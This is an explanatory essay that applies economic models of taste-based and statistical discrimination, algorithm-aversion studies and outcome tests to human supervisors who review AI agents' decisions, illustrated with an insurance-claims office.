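# Telling statistical from taste-based distrust of AI agents in human oversight

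## Two reasons to distrust a machine's decision

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, has the power to check and change an AI system's decisions. Overseers may treat a machine's decision more strictly than a colleague's. Suppose a supervisor at an insurance company reviews two files. Both propose to pay the claimant 4,000 dollars for a burst pipe, and the photographs, plumber's bill and written reasons are identical. One file has a colleague's name on it, and the other has the name of an AI agent, a system that works through a task in several steps with little direction from a person. The supervisor approves the colleague's file and rejects the agent's.

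The supervisor may reject the agent's decision for either of two reasons, and the rejection looks the same in both cases. The supervisor may think that the agent gets more claims wrong than the colleague does. Two files that look alike can differ in something neither shows, such as whether anyone checked that the plumber exists, and the name on the cover is some evidence about that. Or the supervisor may think the agent is just as reliable as the colleague but object to a machine deciding who gets paid.

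Overseers can approve a decision, reject it, override it (depart from what the system decided or recommended) or recheck it before letting it through. Each of these acts has several possible causes. Someone who rechecks every file from the agent may have caught it in errors before, may resent it, or may be following a company rule. Overrides are even harder to interpret, because the overseer sometimes knows a fact that the system lacked, such as that the claimant moved out in March. If an overseer treats the same decision more strictly when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, the source mattered to them, but the comparison doesn't show why.

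### Taste and belief

Economists who study discrimination have worked on this gap between act and motive since the 1950s. Onuchic's (2022) survey of the field, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination as differential treatment of ostensibly equal agents, based solely on their observable identities. The definition deliberately leaves out motive. Theories of discrimination fall into two families, according to the motive they propose.

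The older family goes back to Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. Economists had commonly assumed that employers consider only a worker's productivity. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled dropping that assumption and using "discrimination coefficients" to include race, gender and other personal traits in people's tastes. An employer with a coefficient *d* against some group acts as though a wage *w* for its members were *w*(1 + *d*). With *d* at 0.25, a worker who costs 20 dollars an hour feels like one who costs 25, so the employer would rather pay 24 dollars to an equally productive worker from another group. The employer judges both workers' output correctly and pays four dollars an hour more to satisfy the preference, a position Becker summed up in 1993 as "I'm losing", according to the National Science and Technology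 Medals Foundation.

In the insurance office, the corresponding measure is how much accuracy or time the supervisor would give up to have a person decide.

Edmund Phelps showed in 1972 how unequal treatment can arise without any such taste. In his model, as Onuchic presents it, an employer wants to know a worker's productivity *p* but sees only the worker's group *j* and an imperfect signal, *θ* = *p* + *ε*, where *ε* is random noise. Productivity in the group follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*<sub>j</sub> and variance *σ*<sub>j</sub>², and the noise has mean zero and variance *σ*<sub>εj</sub>². The employer's best estimate is then a weighted average of the signal and the group's mean:

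E[*p* | *θ*, *j*] = *k*<sub>j</sub>*θ* + (1 − *k*<sub>j</sub>)*μ*<sub>j</sub>, where *k*<sub>j</sub> = *σ*<sub>j</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>j</sub>² + *σ*<sub>εj</sub>²).

The weight *k* is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences between workers. Two workers might both score 70 on a test, one from a group with a mean of 60 and the other from a group with a mean of 50. If *k* is one half for both groups, the employer expects 65 from the first worker and 60 from the second, even with no feelings about either group. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

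A difference in noise has a similar effect even when the means are the same. If both groups average 60 but the test is informative for one (*k* = 0.8) and poor for the other (*k* = 0.4), a score of 70 yields estimates of 68 and 64. At a score of 50 the order flips, to 52 and 56, because the employer also gives less weight to low scores on the poor test. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to oversight. An agent that writes equally fluent reasons for its good and bad decisions gives the reviewer a noisy signal, so a persuasive file from it should sway the reviewer less than one from a clerk whose muddled reasoning shows in the writing. This argument extends Phelps's model, and whether reviewers think this way is an empirical question.

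In *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 working paper published in 1973, Kenneth Arrow argued that the difference between groups need not exist before employers believe in it. As Becker summarises the idea, if employers believe that members of a minority are less productive, those members may invest less in education and skills, and the belief comes true. Something similar could happen in the oversight of AI agents, with the company that runs the agent in the worker's place. The company decides whether to connect the agent to the repair records or pay for proper testing, and it has less reason to spend the money if it expects its reviewers to throw out the agent's work anyway.

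Both Phelps and Arrow took the employer's beliefs to be correct, at least once the loop has closed, and for a long time the field mostly followed them. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the papers on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. About 62 percent distinguished taste from statistical motives when discussing the source of discrimination, but fewer than 7 percent accounted for mistaken beliefs in their analysis. People form such beliefs when they fall back on stereotypes or lack information. The paper also points out that mistakes can persist where decisions bring little or no feedback. An overseer who rejects the agent's file gets no such feedback, since nobody will learn whether the payment would have been correct.

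With that addition there are three kinds of distrust, which the insurance office can illustrate. Suppose the agent gets 6 claims in 100 wrong and the colleague gets 3 wrong. A supervisor who knows this and is stricter with the agent because of it shows accurate statistical distrust. If both get 3 in 100 wrong but the supervisor believes the agent gets 6 wrong, the same strictness is inaccurate statistical distrust. If the supervisor knows that both get 3 wrong, has the same amount at stake in either file, and still rejects only the agent's, the distrust is taste-based.

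Real supervisors may distrust a machine for both reasons. False belief and dislike are also less distinct in practice than in their definitions, because someone who dislikes machines may come to believe bad things about them. Bohren and colleagues propose separating the two by giving people credible information about actual performance. Someone who was merely misinformed should adjust, but someone whose belief was a cover for dislike probably will not.

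Statistical and taste-based distrust call for different remedies. Better information about the individual case should shrink statistical discrimination, according to CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers. Better information would not reduce the distrust of a supervisor who already has the facts and objects to the machine itself.

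### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Since the 1950s, psychologists have collected evidence that simple statistical formulas forecast better than human experts, along with anecdotes of experts who refused to believe it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave this refusal its current name and ran five studies of it. The machine in these studies was a statistical model that combined a few facts about each case, so it was much simpler than an AI agent.

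In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted past students' percentile rank in the class from eight pieces of information, such as test scores and work experience. Some first saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model was the better choice in every condition. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat them. Two further studies, on airline passenger numbers, gave the same result, although the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. Another study found the same when the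 alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, a choice closer to that of an overseer comparing a machine with a colleague.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in the first study how accurate they thought the model and they themselves were. By the standard used for payment, the model was right about 18 times in 100 and the participants about 14. People with no experience of either guessed 47 for the model and 37 for themselves, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28 and 33. Watching the model brought their estimate of it much closer to the truth, but they lowered their estimate of themselves far less, so they wrongly believed they were more accurate than the model. They seem to have turned away from the model because of this mistaken comparison.

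Belief does not seem to explain all of the distrust, though. Participants who had watched both forecasters still put the model ahead on average, at 37 against 32, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human. A taste for human judgment would produce that pattern, but so would a five-point confidence scale too coarse to register a small difference in belief. Pride may also have played a part, since in most of the studies the human forecaster was the participant. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that their questions might not fully capture people's disdain for a model they had seen err.

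Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's, whatever the reason. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five mechanisms in its abstract alone: a desire for agency, a negative moral or emotional reaction, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance about why algorithms perform well, and a harsher reaction to an algorithm's error than to a person's.

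These do not all fit neatly under taste or belief. The moral reaction is close to Becker's taste, and the faith in experts is a belief, which may be right or wrong depending on the expert. The desire for agency is neither if the same person would be just as unwilling to leave the decision to a colleague. Harshness towards a machine's error could be a taste or an inference. A fault in an agent may recur in every copy of it, so one bad decision can be stronger evidence of further errors than one clerk's mistake is of errors by other clerks.

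Sunstein and Gaffe also observe that writers apply the term "algorithm aversion" to cases where the algorithm is better, where nobody knows which is better, and where people are better. Aversion looks like a clear mistake only in the first case. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, the economist Antoniou (2025) applies the economic distinction to this aversion, dividing it into a belief-based part, which concerns how capable people think algorithms are, and a preference-based part, a discomfort that persists when performance is the same. Antoniou reads the earlier research as leaving the source of the aversion unclear.

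The aversion is not universal either. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The first group moved 45 percent of the way from their first guess to the advice, and the second group moved 30 percent. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers expected aversion.

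National security professionals experienced in forecasting were an exception. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This matters for oversight because the overseer is often a professional in the field. The paper also points out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen the model err chose it more often than they chose a human, although many later writers cite those studies as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

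Algorithm appreciation, like algorithm aversion, doesn't show what motivates people. Those who favour an algorithm's estimate may believe that algorithms are good with numbers, or they may like how it feels to rely on one.

### Where the analogy stops

Prejudice harms the workers whom employers turn away, and that harm is much of the reason people measure discrimination. In "taste-based distrust", the word "taste" describes how an overseer weighs decisions, and implies nothing about whether an AI system has interests or can be wronged. In the insurance office, any harm from the distrust falls on the claimant who waits for the money and on the company that pays for a second review.

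The condition of equal stakes also needs more care with machines. If a human colleague answers for their own mistakes but the supervisor must answer for the agent's, the supervisor may reject the agent's file only to avoid being held responsible for an error. An observer who ignored this difference would mistake the supervisor's caution for taste-based distrust.

AI systems differ from one another, and from one task to the next, far more than human groups do. To keep the experiment tractable, Antoniou adapts a model of gender discrimination in which each worker's ability stays fixed over time and ability varies equally within both groups, so humans and algorithms can differ only in their averages. In practice, the label "AI agent" may cover both a two-year-old system and its new replacement, and the replacement may read invoices almost perfectly but still miss forged ones. An overseer's accurate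 belief can become wrong within months because the system has changed, even if the overseer has not. Calling a belief about "AI" accurate or inaccurate therefore makes little sense without specifying the system, the task and the date. Dietvorst and colleagues noted that their studies had not explored the ways in which algorithms vary.

The supervisor's rejected file raises two questions. The first is how anyone else could find out which kind of distrust led to the rejection. Economists have two main tools for this: outcome tests, which compare how decisions from two sources turn out, and belief elicitation, which means asking people for their estimates, usually with payment for honest and accurate answers. The second question is which kinds of distrust help oversight catch bad decisions, and which only make it slower or less fair to the people who depend on the result.

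## A model of the overseer, and why behaviour alone does not show the motive

An explicit account of what an overseer knows and wants makes it easier to find out which kind of distrust led to a rejection. Antoniou provides one by adapting a model of gender discrimination from *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019). In Antoniou's version, an evaluator approves or rejects work by humans and by algorithms, as an overseer does.

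In this model, the overseer is the supervisor from the insurance office. Each file has a quality *q*, which the supervisor can't observe. The photographs, the bill and the written reasons together give a signal *s*, equal to *q* plus random noise. The supervisor also knows whether the colleague (H, for human) or the agent (A, for algorithm) prepared the file. For each source *g*, the supervisor believes the average quality of its work is *μ*<sub>g</sub> and bears a cost *c*<sub>g</sub> when approving that work, whatever its quality. Approving a file is worth *q* − *c*<sub>g</sub> and rejecting it is worth nothing, so the supervisor approves whenever expected quality is at least *c*<sub>g</sub>.

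Expected quality is a weighted average of belief and signal, as in Phelps's model. The supervisor therefore values a file at

*wμ*<sub>g</sub> + (1 − *w*)*s* − *c*<sub>g</sub>, where *w* = *τ*<sub>q</sub> / (*τ*<sub>q</sub> + *τ*<sub>η</sub>).

The letter *τ* stands for precision, which is one divided by the variance. A high *τ*<sub>q</sub> means that the quality of a source's work stays close to its average, and a high *τ*<sub>η</sub> means that the signal contains little noise. With a vague file the supervisor leans on prior belief and *w* is close to one. With a file that settles the matter, *w* is close to zero. Now take two files with the same signal, one from each source, and subtract the value of the agent's from the value of the colleague's. The signal cancels out:

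gap = [*τ*<sub>q</sub> / (*τ*<sub>q</sub> + *τ*<sub>η</sub>)] (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>A</sub>) + (*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>)

The difference in *μ*, which is the believed gap in ability, is multiplied by the weight on prior belief, while the difference in *c*, which is the taste, counts in full.

This gap is between valuations, and it doesn't always change decisions. For example, a supervisor called Ruth measures quality in points and, when she feels no distaste for approving a file, approves it if she values it at zero or more. She expects 10 points on average from the colleague and 0 from the agent, and she gives that expectation and the signal *s* equal weight. Her distaste for approving the agent's work is equivalent to losing 3 points. She therefore values a colleague's file at 5 + 0.5*s* and an agent's at 0.5*s* − 3, a gap of 8 whatever the signal. She approves the colleague's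 files from a signal of −10 upwards and the agent's from 6 upwards, so her decisions differ only for files between those two points. In an office where nearly every file has a signal above 6, she would treat the colleague's and the agent's files almost identically.

Antoniou defines algorithm aversion as a difference in votes, but derives the formula by assuming that both files get a positive vote and subtracting their valuations. The original gender model does not need this step, because its evaluators report a number instead of a yes or no.

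A gap of zero doesn't prove that a supervisor is neutral, either. Belief and taste cancel if they are opposite and equally large after weighting. Someone who expects 10 points more from the colleague (worth 5 at a weight of 0.5), but finds the agent's work 5 points more agreeable to approve, would treat the two alike. Antoniou describes such cases correctly in words, but the accompanying inequalities swap the two costs, so belief and taste would add up instead of cancelling. The balance also holds only at that weight. At a weight of 0.1, the belief is worth only 1 point, and the same person would favour the agent by 4.

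### Three supervisors with the same record

Two other supervisors, Omar and Lena, also expect 10 points from the colleague. Omar expects −6 from the agent, a believed gap of 16, and has no taste for or against it. Lena thinks the agent is as good as the colleague but dislikes approving its work by the equivalent of 8 points. At a weight of 0.5, the resulting gap is 8 points for both, entirely from belief for Omar and entirely from taste for Lena. Like Ruth, both value an agent's file at 0.5*s* − 3, so all three supervisors approve and reject the same files.

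Suppose the company then gives them access to the plumbers' own records, which makes the signal nine times as precise and lowers the weight on prior belief to 0.1. Ruth's gap shrinks to 4 and Omar's to 1.6, but Lena's stays at 8. Antoniou proposes to use this contrast to identify the source of aversion, since better evidence reduces aversion that comes from belief but not aversion that comes from taste.

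Judging whether Ruth's beliefs are correct also requires knowing the true gap in ability. Suppose the colleague's work is really 4 points better. At a weight of 0.5, a supervisor who knew this and had no taste-based distrust would show a gap of 2 points. Ruth's 8-point gap therefore consists of 2 points of accurate statistical distrust, 3 of inaccurate statistical distrust (half of the 6 points by which she overestimates the difference) and 3 of taste-based distrust.

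| Supervisor | Believed ability gap | Accurate belief | Mistaken belief | Taste | Total at weight 0.5 | Total at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Omar | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Lena | 0 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Lena's mistake has a minus sign because it favours the agent. She believes the agent is as good as the colleague, which cancels the 2 points of strictness that a correct belief would have justified.

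### How mistaken beliefs pass for taste

An auditor who sees only the decisions can't tell Ruth, Omar and Lena apart. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren and colleagues describe this problem with "isodiscrimination curves", each of which contains all the combinations of beliefs and preferences that produce the same behaviour. The three supervisors are all on the line where half the believed gap plus the taste equals 8. Even someone who would gain 2 points of pleasure from approving the agent's work, but believes it is 20 points worse, is on this line, because half of 20, minus 2, is 8.

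Their model allows for more kinds of belief than Antoniou's, because evaluators may also disagree about how much quality varies within a group and how noisy its signals are. In one numerical example, an employer requires a signal of 6.25 from one group of workers and 6.75 from another. By the paper's formula, any one of four differences could explain the gap. The employer may require an expected productivity of 6.4 instead of 6 from the disfavoured group, or may believe that the group's average productivity is 3 instead of 5. The employer may also believe that the variance of the group's productivity is a third as large, so that it has fewer outstanding members, or that its signals have three times the noise variance.

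Data on how decisions turn out help only partly. If the auditor measures the true ability gap of 4 and assumes that the supervisors know it, belief explains 2 of the 8 points and the auditor attributes the other 6 to taste. That is twice Ruth's actual taste and less than Lena's, and Omar has none. Bohren and colleagues prove more generally that assuming correct beliefs overstates the taste against a group when mistaken beliefs increase discrimination, and understates it when they reduce it. The auditor can still rule out that any of the three supervisors acts on accurate beliefs alone, since that would produce a gap of 2.

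Researchers may often have made this error. Bohren and colleagues found that fewer than 7 percent of the papers they reviewed accounted for mistaken beliefs. Of the 105 papers, 49 formally tested whether motives were taste-based or statistical, but only 11 discussed whether beliefs might be wrong. They consider mistaken belief a reasonable alternative interpretation of the results in nearly all the papers that neither discussed nor tested it. That judgement doesn't show that the original interpretations were wrong.

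Economists left out mistaken beliefs because, as Aigner and Cain (1977) argued in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, employers who misjudge a group lose money to competitors who judge it better. Aigner and Cain found mistakes a less plausible explanation of discrimination than taste, since a taste at least gives the employer some satisfaction. They also observed in a footnote that a gap between believed and true productivity is analytically equivalent to a taste, the confusion the later paper warns about. The argument from competition is weaker for oversight, because a salaried reviewer who rejects good files doesn't go out of business and may never learn that the files were good.

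### Pulling the motives apart

Changing the amount of evidence can partly separate taste from belief. If the auditor observes Ruth's gap at both weights, then half her believed ability gap plus her taste equals 8, and a tenth of it plus her taste equals 4. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that four tenths of the believed gap is 4 points, so the believed gap is 10 points and the taste is 3. Bohren and colleagues show that this approach also identifies taste in their richer model, although it can't identify which of the several beliefs accounts for the rest.

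The additional evidence has to be of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. Suppose the insurance company had shown its supervisors only photographs and now adds written reasons. A supervisor may think reasons are informative from a colleague but worthless from an agent. The new evidence then changes the two weights by different amounts, and the auditor's subtraction no longer works.

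*The Dynamics of Discrimination* includes a field test of the idea. Bohren and colleagues posted questions and answers on a large mathematics forum under male or female usernames. Users are supposed to vote on answers by whether they are correct, but on questions by whether they are interesting, useful or well researched. Among new accounts, questions posted under female names earned fewer positive votes than those under male names, while votes on answers did not differ significantly. A taste against women should have lowered the votes for both. The result fits an explanation based on belief, though questions and answers may differ in ways other than how precisely voters can judge their quality.

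Once the accounts had built up high reputations, questions under female names did better than those under male names. In the model, if everyone shares correct beliefs, a gap can shrink as a worker's record grows, but it can't reverse. A reversal can occur if some evaluators hold mistaken beliefs and others know it, because those others infer that a woman had to do better work than a man to earn the same reputation. By the same logic, an agent with a thousand approvals from reviewers known to be hostile would deserve more confidence than a clerk with a thousand approvals from friends.

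Choices can sometimes reveal beliefs. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives conditions under which researchers can detect systematic prediction mistakes in settings such as hiring, medical diagnosis and pretrial release. Any such conditions must limit what the decision maker may care about, because a preference that can vary with every detail of a case could explain any decision.

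Economists often use bets to measure beliefs, but this also requires a restriction on preferences. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that ordinary choices don't identify beliefs unless preferences are "state-independent", meaning that a reward is worth the same whichever way the facts turn out. A supervisor who would lose a bonus if the agent's file were faulty might bet on a fault as insurance, which would make them look more pessimistic about the agent than they are.

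### When one source is harder to read

Besides equal variation in ability, Antoniou assumes that signals about humans and algorithms are equally noisy. This keeps the formula simple, because the two sources then share one weight. If the weights differ, the signal no longer cancels. For a supervisor with no taste who expects the same average *μ* from both sources, the gap becomes

(*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>H</sub>)(*s* − *μ*).

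In the earlier example of two unequal tests, the average is 60 and the weight on prior belief is 0.6 for the agent and 0.2 for the colleague. The agent's file is therefore rated 4 points below the colleague's at a signal of 70 and 4 points above it at 50. An observer who looked only at impressive files and relied on the equal-variance formula would attribute the gap to taste, even though the overseer believes the two are equally able on average.

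Aigner and Cain applied this case to Black and white workers, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They showed that a less reliable test doesn't by itself lower a group's average pay. Employers keep their estimates of individual workers closer to the group's average, so more able workers tend to earn less than their work is worth and less able workers tend to earn more, and these differences balance out.

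The balance fails if employers dislike risk. Aigner and Cain let the employer maximise expected productivity minus a penalty, *k* × Var(*q* | *s*), where the variance is the employer's remaining uncertainty after seeing the signal and *k* is the strength of the aversion. Suppose that quality has a variance of 100 in both groups. The supervisor's remaining variance is then 20 for the colleague's files and 60 for the agent's. With *k* at 0.1, the penalties are 2 and 6 points. If a file from each has the average signal of 60, the supervisor expects the same quality from both but values them at 58 and 54. The supervisor can therefore be stricter with the agent without disliking machines or believing that they do worse work on average.

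A high bar has a similar effect even without risk aversion. If the supervisor approves only files with an expected quality of 65 or more, a colleague's file needs a signal of 66.25 and an agent's needs 72.5, because the agent's noisier signal moves the supervisor's estimate less far from the average. Fang and Moro's (2010) survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* describes a variant in which candidates compete for a limited number of jobs. As the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that the group with clearer signals takes every job approaches one. A reviewer with time for only a few of many proposals might favour human ones for this reason alone.

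The effect reverses when the bar is low. At a required quality of 55, the colleague's file needs a signal of 53.75, while the agent's needs only 47.5. Bohren and colleagues distinguish "cherry-picking", where the evaluator would reject a candidate without further evidence, from "lemon-dropping", where the evaluator would accept one. Noise hurts a group in the first case and helps it in the second. Much routine oversight probably resembles lemon-dropping, since most files are sound and the reviewer is looking for the bad ones. If so, a risk-neutral reviewer should be more lenient with the source that is harder to read, and strictness towards that source would need another explanation, such as risk aversion.

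Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion could account for wage differences of 10 to 30 percent between equally educated workers. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, less cautious employers will compete for undervalued workers, and a large risk penalty gives someone a reason to design a better test. An insurer with thousands of small claims can likewise absorb scattered errors. It is more exposed to a single fault that an agent repeats across all the claims, so some extra caution towards the agent may be reasonable even at the same average error rate.

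### Slow updating and changeable tastes

Antoniou's test also requires overseers to update by Bayes' rule, giving evidence exactly the weight its precision warrants. Suppose that when the plumbers' records arrive, Omar trusts them for the colleague's files but treats the agent's files as no clearer than before. At a signal of 10, he values the colleague's file at 10 and the agent's at 2, just as he did with the poorer evidence. His gap is still 8, so an auditor would conclude that he has Lena's taste, when in fact he has a poor opinion of the agent and tends to ignore evidence against that opinion. Such uneven updating is a real possibility, since people in studies by Dietvorst and colleagues turned away from a model after seeing it err, even when it had outperformed them.

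The opposite mistake arises if tastes vary with the task. Antoniou's experiment compared questions that have clear mathematical answers with questions of judgement, and assumed that a dislike of algorithms would be the same for both. But a supervisor might hardly mind an agent adding up invoices and very much mind it deciding whether a family's hardship deserves an exception. If that taste is worth 8 points for hardship cases and 1.6 for invoices, the gap falls from 8 to 1.6 as the work becomes more objective, which is exactly Omar's pattern. Antoniou classifies the lower acceptance of algorithms in subjective tasks as a matter of belief about their ability. That may be right for many people, but we can't confirm it with the formula, because a change in taste would produce the same fall.

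People may also hide a taste when the right answer is obvious. Bohren and colleagues considered whether evaluators who don't want to look prejudiced might behave better on clear-cut questions, but thought it unlikely on their forum because votes were anonymous. A supervisor whose name is on every rejection has more reason to worry about looking prejudiced. Keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of evidence avoids the problem of a taste that varies with the task, but supervisors may still hide a taste when the evidence is better, because a wrongful rejection is then easier to spot.

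### What the cost term takes in

In Antoniou's model, *c* represents a "disamenity", or discomfort, in approving a source's work, but the mathematics does not limit it to discomfort. Bohren and colleagues make this explicit in their model. An employer who hires a worker of productivity *a* from group *g* receives *m*<sub>g</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>g</sub>, and one who does not hire receives *u*. The employer hires when expected productivity exceeds (*u* − *b*<sub>g</sub>) / *m*<sub>g</sub>. Anything that makes one group's work more or less rewarding to accept changes *b* or *m*, and therefore the threshold, whether or not prejudice is involved.

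Fear of blame is an example. Suppose 3 files in 100 are faulty, whatever their source, but the company reprimands the supervisor only for faults in the agent's files. If avoiding a reprimand is worth 100 points to the supervisor, each approval of the agent's work loses the supervisor 3 points on average. That equals Ruth's taste, yet this supervisor may have no feelings about machines. Legal liability works the same way if the company's insurance covers errors by staff but not by software. So does a loss of control, if a colleague can stop a payment when phoned but the agent's payments go out at once.

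None of these is taste-based distrust, because the stakes differ, but an auditor who subtracted the part due to belief from the total gap would count them all as taste. Some could even be mistaken for belief. For example, a well-documented file is less likely to conceal a fault, so the risk of blame may fall as the evidence improves, just as Omar's gap does.

The distinction affects what a company should do. Bohren and colleagues suggest that contact between groups may reduce a preference that rests on prejudice, but will probably do little about one that rests on sanctions or values. If a supervisor is worried about a reprimand, changing the rule on reprimands might help, but getting to know the agent wouldn't.

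Aigner and Cain warned, however, that one can always explain discrimination away by attaching a cost to some group characteristic that has no direct relation to the group's work. A supervisor who dislikes machines could likewise cite liability every time. An auditor therefore needs evidence of the cost other than the rejections themselves, such as the wording of the insurance policy or a record of who received reprimands. The company could also make the supervisor equally responsible for both kinds of file. If the gap stayed the same, fear of blame would be a poor explanation for it.

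## What the results of approved decisions can reveal

Approvals and rejections alone can't show why a supervisor is stricter with the agent. Approved claims provide more evidence because some later turn out to be fraudulent or wrongly calculated. Becker proposed in 1957, and again in the version of his Nobel lecture published in 1993, that researchers could use such results to find out whether a decision maker holds two groups to different standards.

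Becker's example was mortgage lending. To look for discrimination, economists can compare approval rates, which they call a benchmark test. A lower approval rate for Black applicants than for white ones may reflect discrimination, or weaker finances that the researcher can't see. An outcome test looks at how the approved loans perform. If loans to Black borrowers earn more than loans to white borrowers, the bank has probably turned down Black applicants who would have been better customers than some of the white ones it accepted. Like Becker's employer, the bank pays for its bias, here in lost profit.

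*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, by Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), applied the idea to police officers who decide which cars to search. A search succeeds if it turns up contraband. If officers need less suspicion to search Black drivers, those searches should succeed less often, so the sign of bias here is a lower success rate rather than a higher one.

In oversight, the standard is the approval threshold, which is the highest estimated risk of a fault that the overseer will accept. Suppose the supervisor at the insurance company approves a colleague's files up to a risk of 10 percent, but the agent's only up to 5 percent. The files she only just approves are her marginal decisions. About 10 in 100 of the colleague's marginal files will turn out to be faulty, compared with about 5 in 100 of the agent's. So if overseers hold agents to a stricter standard, the agent decisions they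 only just approve will have fewer faults than the human decisions they only just approve.

If a supervisor applies one threshold to both sources, the marginal files will fail equally often even if the agent's work is much worse overall, because she will reject more of it. Accurate statistical distrust therefore passes the test. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) treat this as a shortcoming in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, since accurate statistical discrimination can still harm people. It is an advantage for an auditor who wants to know whether a supervisor's strictness has a sound basis.

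### Why averages mislead

Company records rarely show which approvals were close calls. They show the fault rate among all approved files, most of which may have been far from the threshold. Inferring the threshold from that average is an error known as the inframarginality problem.

Suppose that 80 percent of the colleague's decisions carry a 1 percent risk of a fault and 20 percent carry a 10 percent risk. Half of the agent's decisions carry a 5 percent risk and the other half 9 percent. The supervisor estimates all these risks correctly and applies her thresholds of 10 and 5 percent. She approves everything from the colleague, and the fault rate is

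0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

She approves only the safer half of the agent's files, which has a fault rate of 5 percent. She is prejudiced against the agent, since she rejects its files with a 9 percent risk and approves the colleague's with a 10 percent risk. But an auditor who compared the average fault rates of approved files would see that the agent's fail almost twice as often as the colleague's. The auditor would conclude that she was too lenient with the agent, and might even advise her to be stricter.

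The average misleads because the colleague produces so many very safe files, and it would mislead even if the supervisor had no prejudice. If the supervisor approved files from both sources with up to a 10 percent risk of failure, the agent's approved work would fail 7 percent of the time and the colleague's still 2.8 percent. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a similar example from policing. In it, white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10 percent chance will find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers, although they treat both groups alike.

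Knowles, Persico and Todd addressed this problem with a model in which drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of getting caught, and officers weigh the value of a find against the burden of a search. If one type of driver carried contraband more often, officers would search that type more, and more of those drivers would stop carrying it. In equilibrium, the average success rate of searches equals the officers' threshold, so a researcher can infer the threshold from the average. Simoiu and colleagues cite the criticism that every driver would have to know exactly how likely a search was. The model fits AI agents even less well. An agent would have to take more care over exactly the kinds of claim that supervisors check most, which is unlikely unless the company retrains or instructs it to do so.

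### Comparing strict and lenient overseers

Researchers can get closer to the marginal decisions when cases are randomly assigned to several decision makers who differ in strictness. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applies this approach to judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Bail also has a narrow purpose, mainly to prevent missed court dates and new crimes, whereas a judge who is sentencing someone must also balance retribution and mercy.

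The method works the same way in an insurance office. Suppose a strict supervisor and a lenient one each receive 1,000 randomly assigned files from the colleague and 1,000 from the agent.

| Source | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor | Extra files approved | Faults among the extra files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 800 approved, 8 faulty | 900 approved, 18 faulty | 100 | 10 |
| Agent | 500 approved, 20 faulty | 600 approved, 25 faulty | 100 | 5 |

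The extra files are the ones the lenient supervisor accepts and the strict one would reject, so they lie between the two supervisors' thresholds. Among them, the agent's files fail half as often as the colleague's, which suggests the agent is held to a stricter standard. The average fault rates again suggest the opposite, at 2 percent for the colleague and about 4 percent for the agent under the lenient supervisor.

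In the bail study, among defendants whom judges released but had come close to detaining, white defendants later committed more misconduct than Black defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded that the judges were biased against Black defendants.

Besides random assignment, the subtraction requires that the lenient supervisor approve every file that the strict one would approve. Economists call this monotonicity. Suppose the lenient supervisor accepts 150 agent files that the strict one would reject, 12 of them faulty, but rejects 50 that the strict one would accept, 1 of them faulty. The lenient supervisor still approves 100 more files overall, and 11 more faulty ones. The auditor would report a marginal fault rate of 11 percent, although the rate was 8 percent among the 150 files and 2 percent among the 50.

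The method also assumes that supervisors affect the results only by approving or rejecting files. That may be a reasonable assumption for bail judges, but reviewers often correct a file before approving it. A supervisor who corrected the agent's files but not the colleague's would make the agent's marginal work look better than it was. If there are only two supervisors and their thresholds are far apart, the extra files approved by the more lenient one include many that were not close calls for either, and the problem of inframarginality returns.

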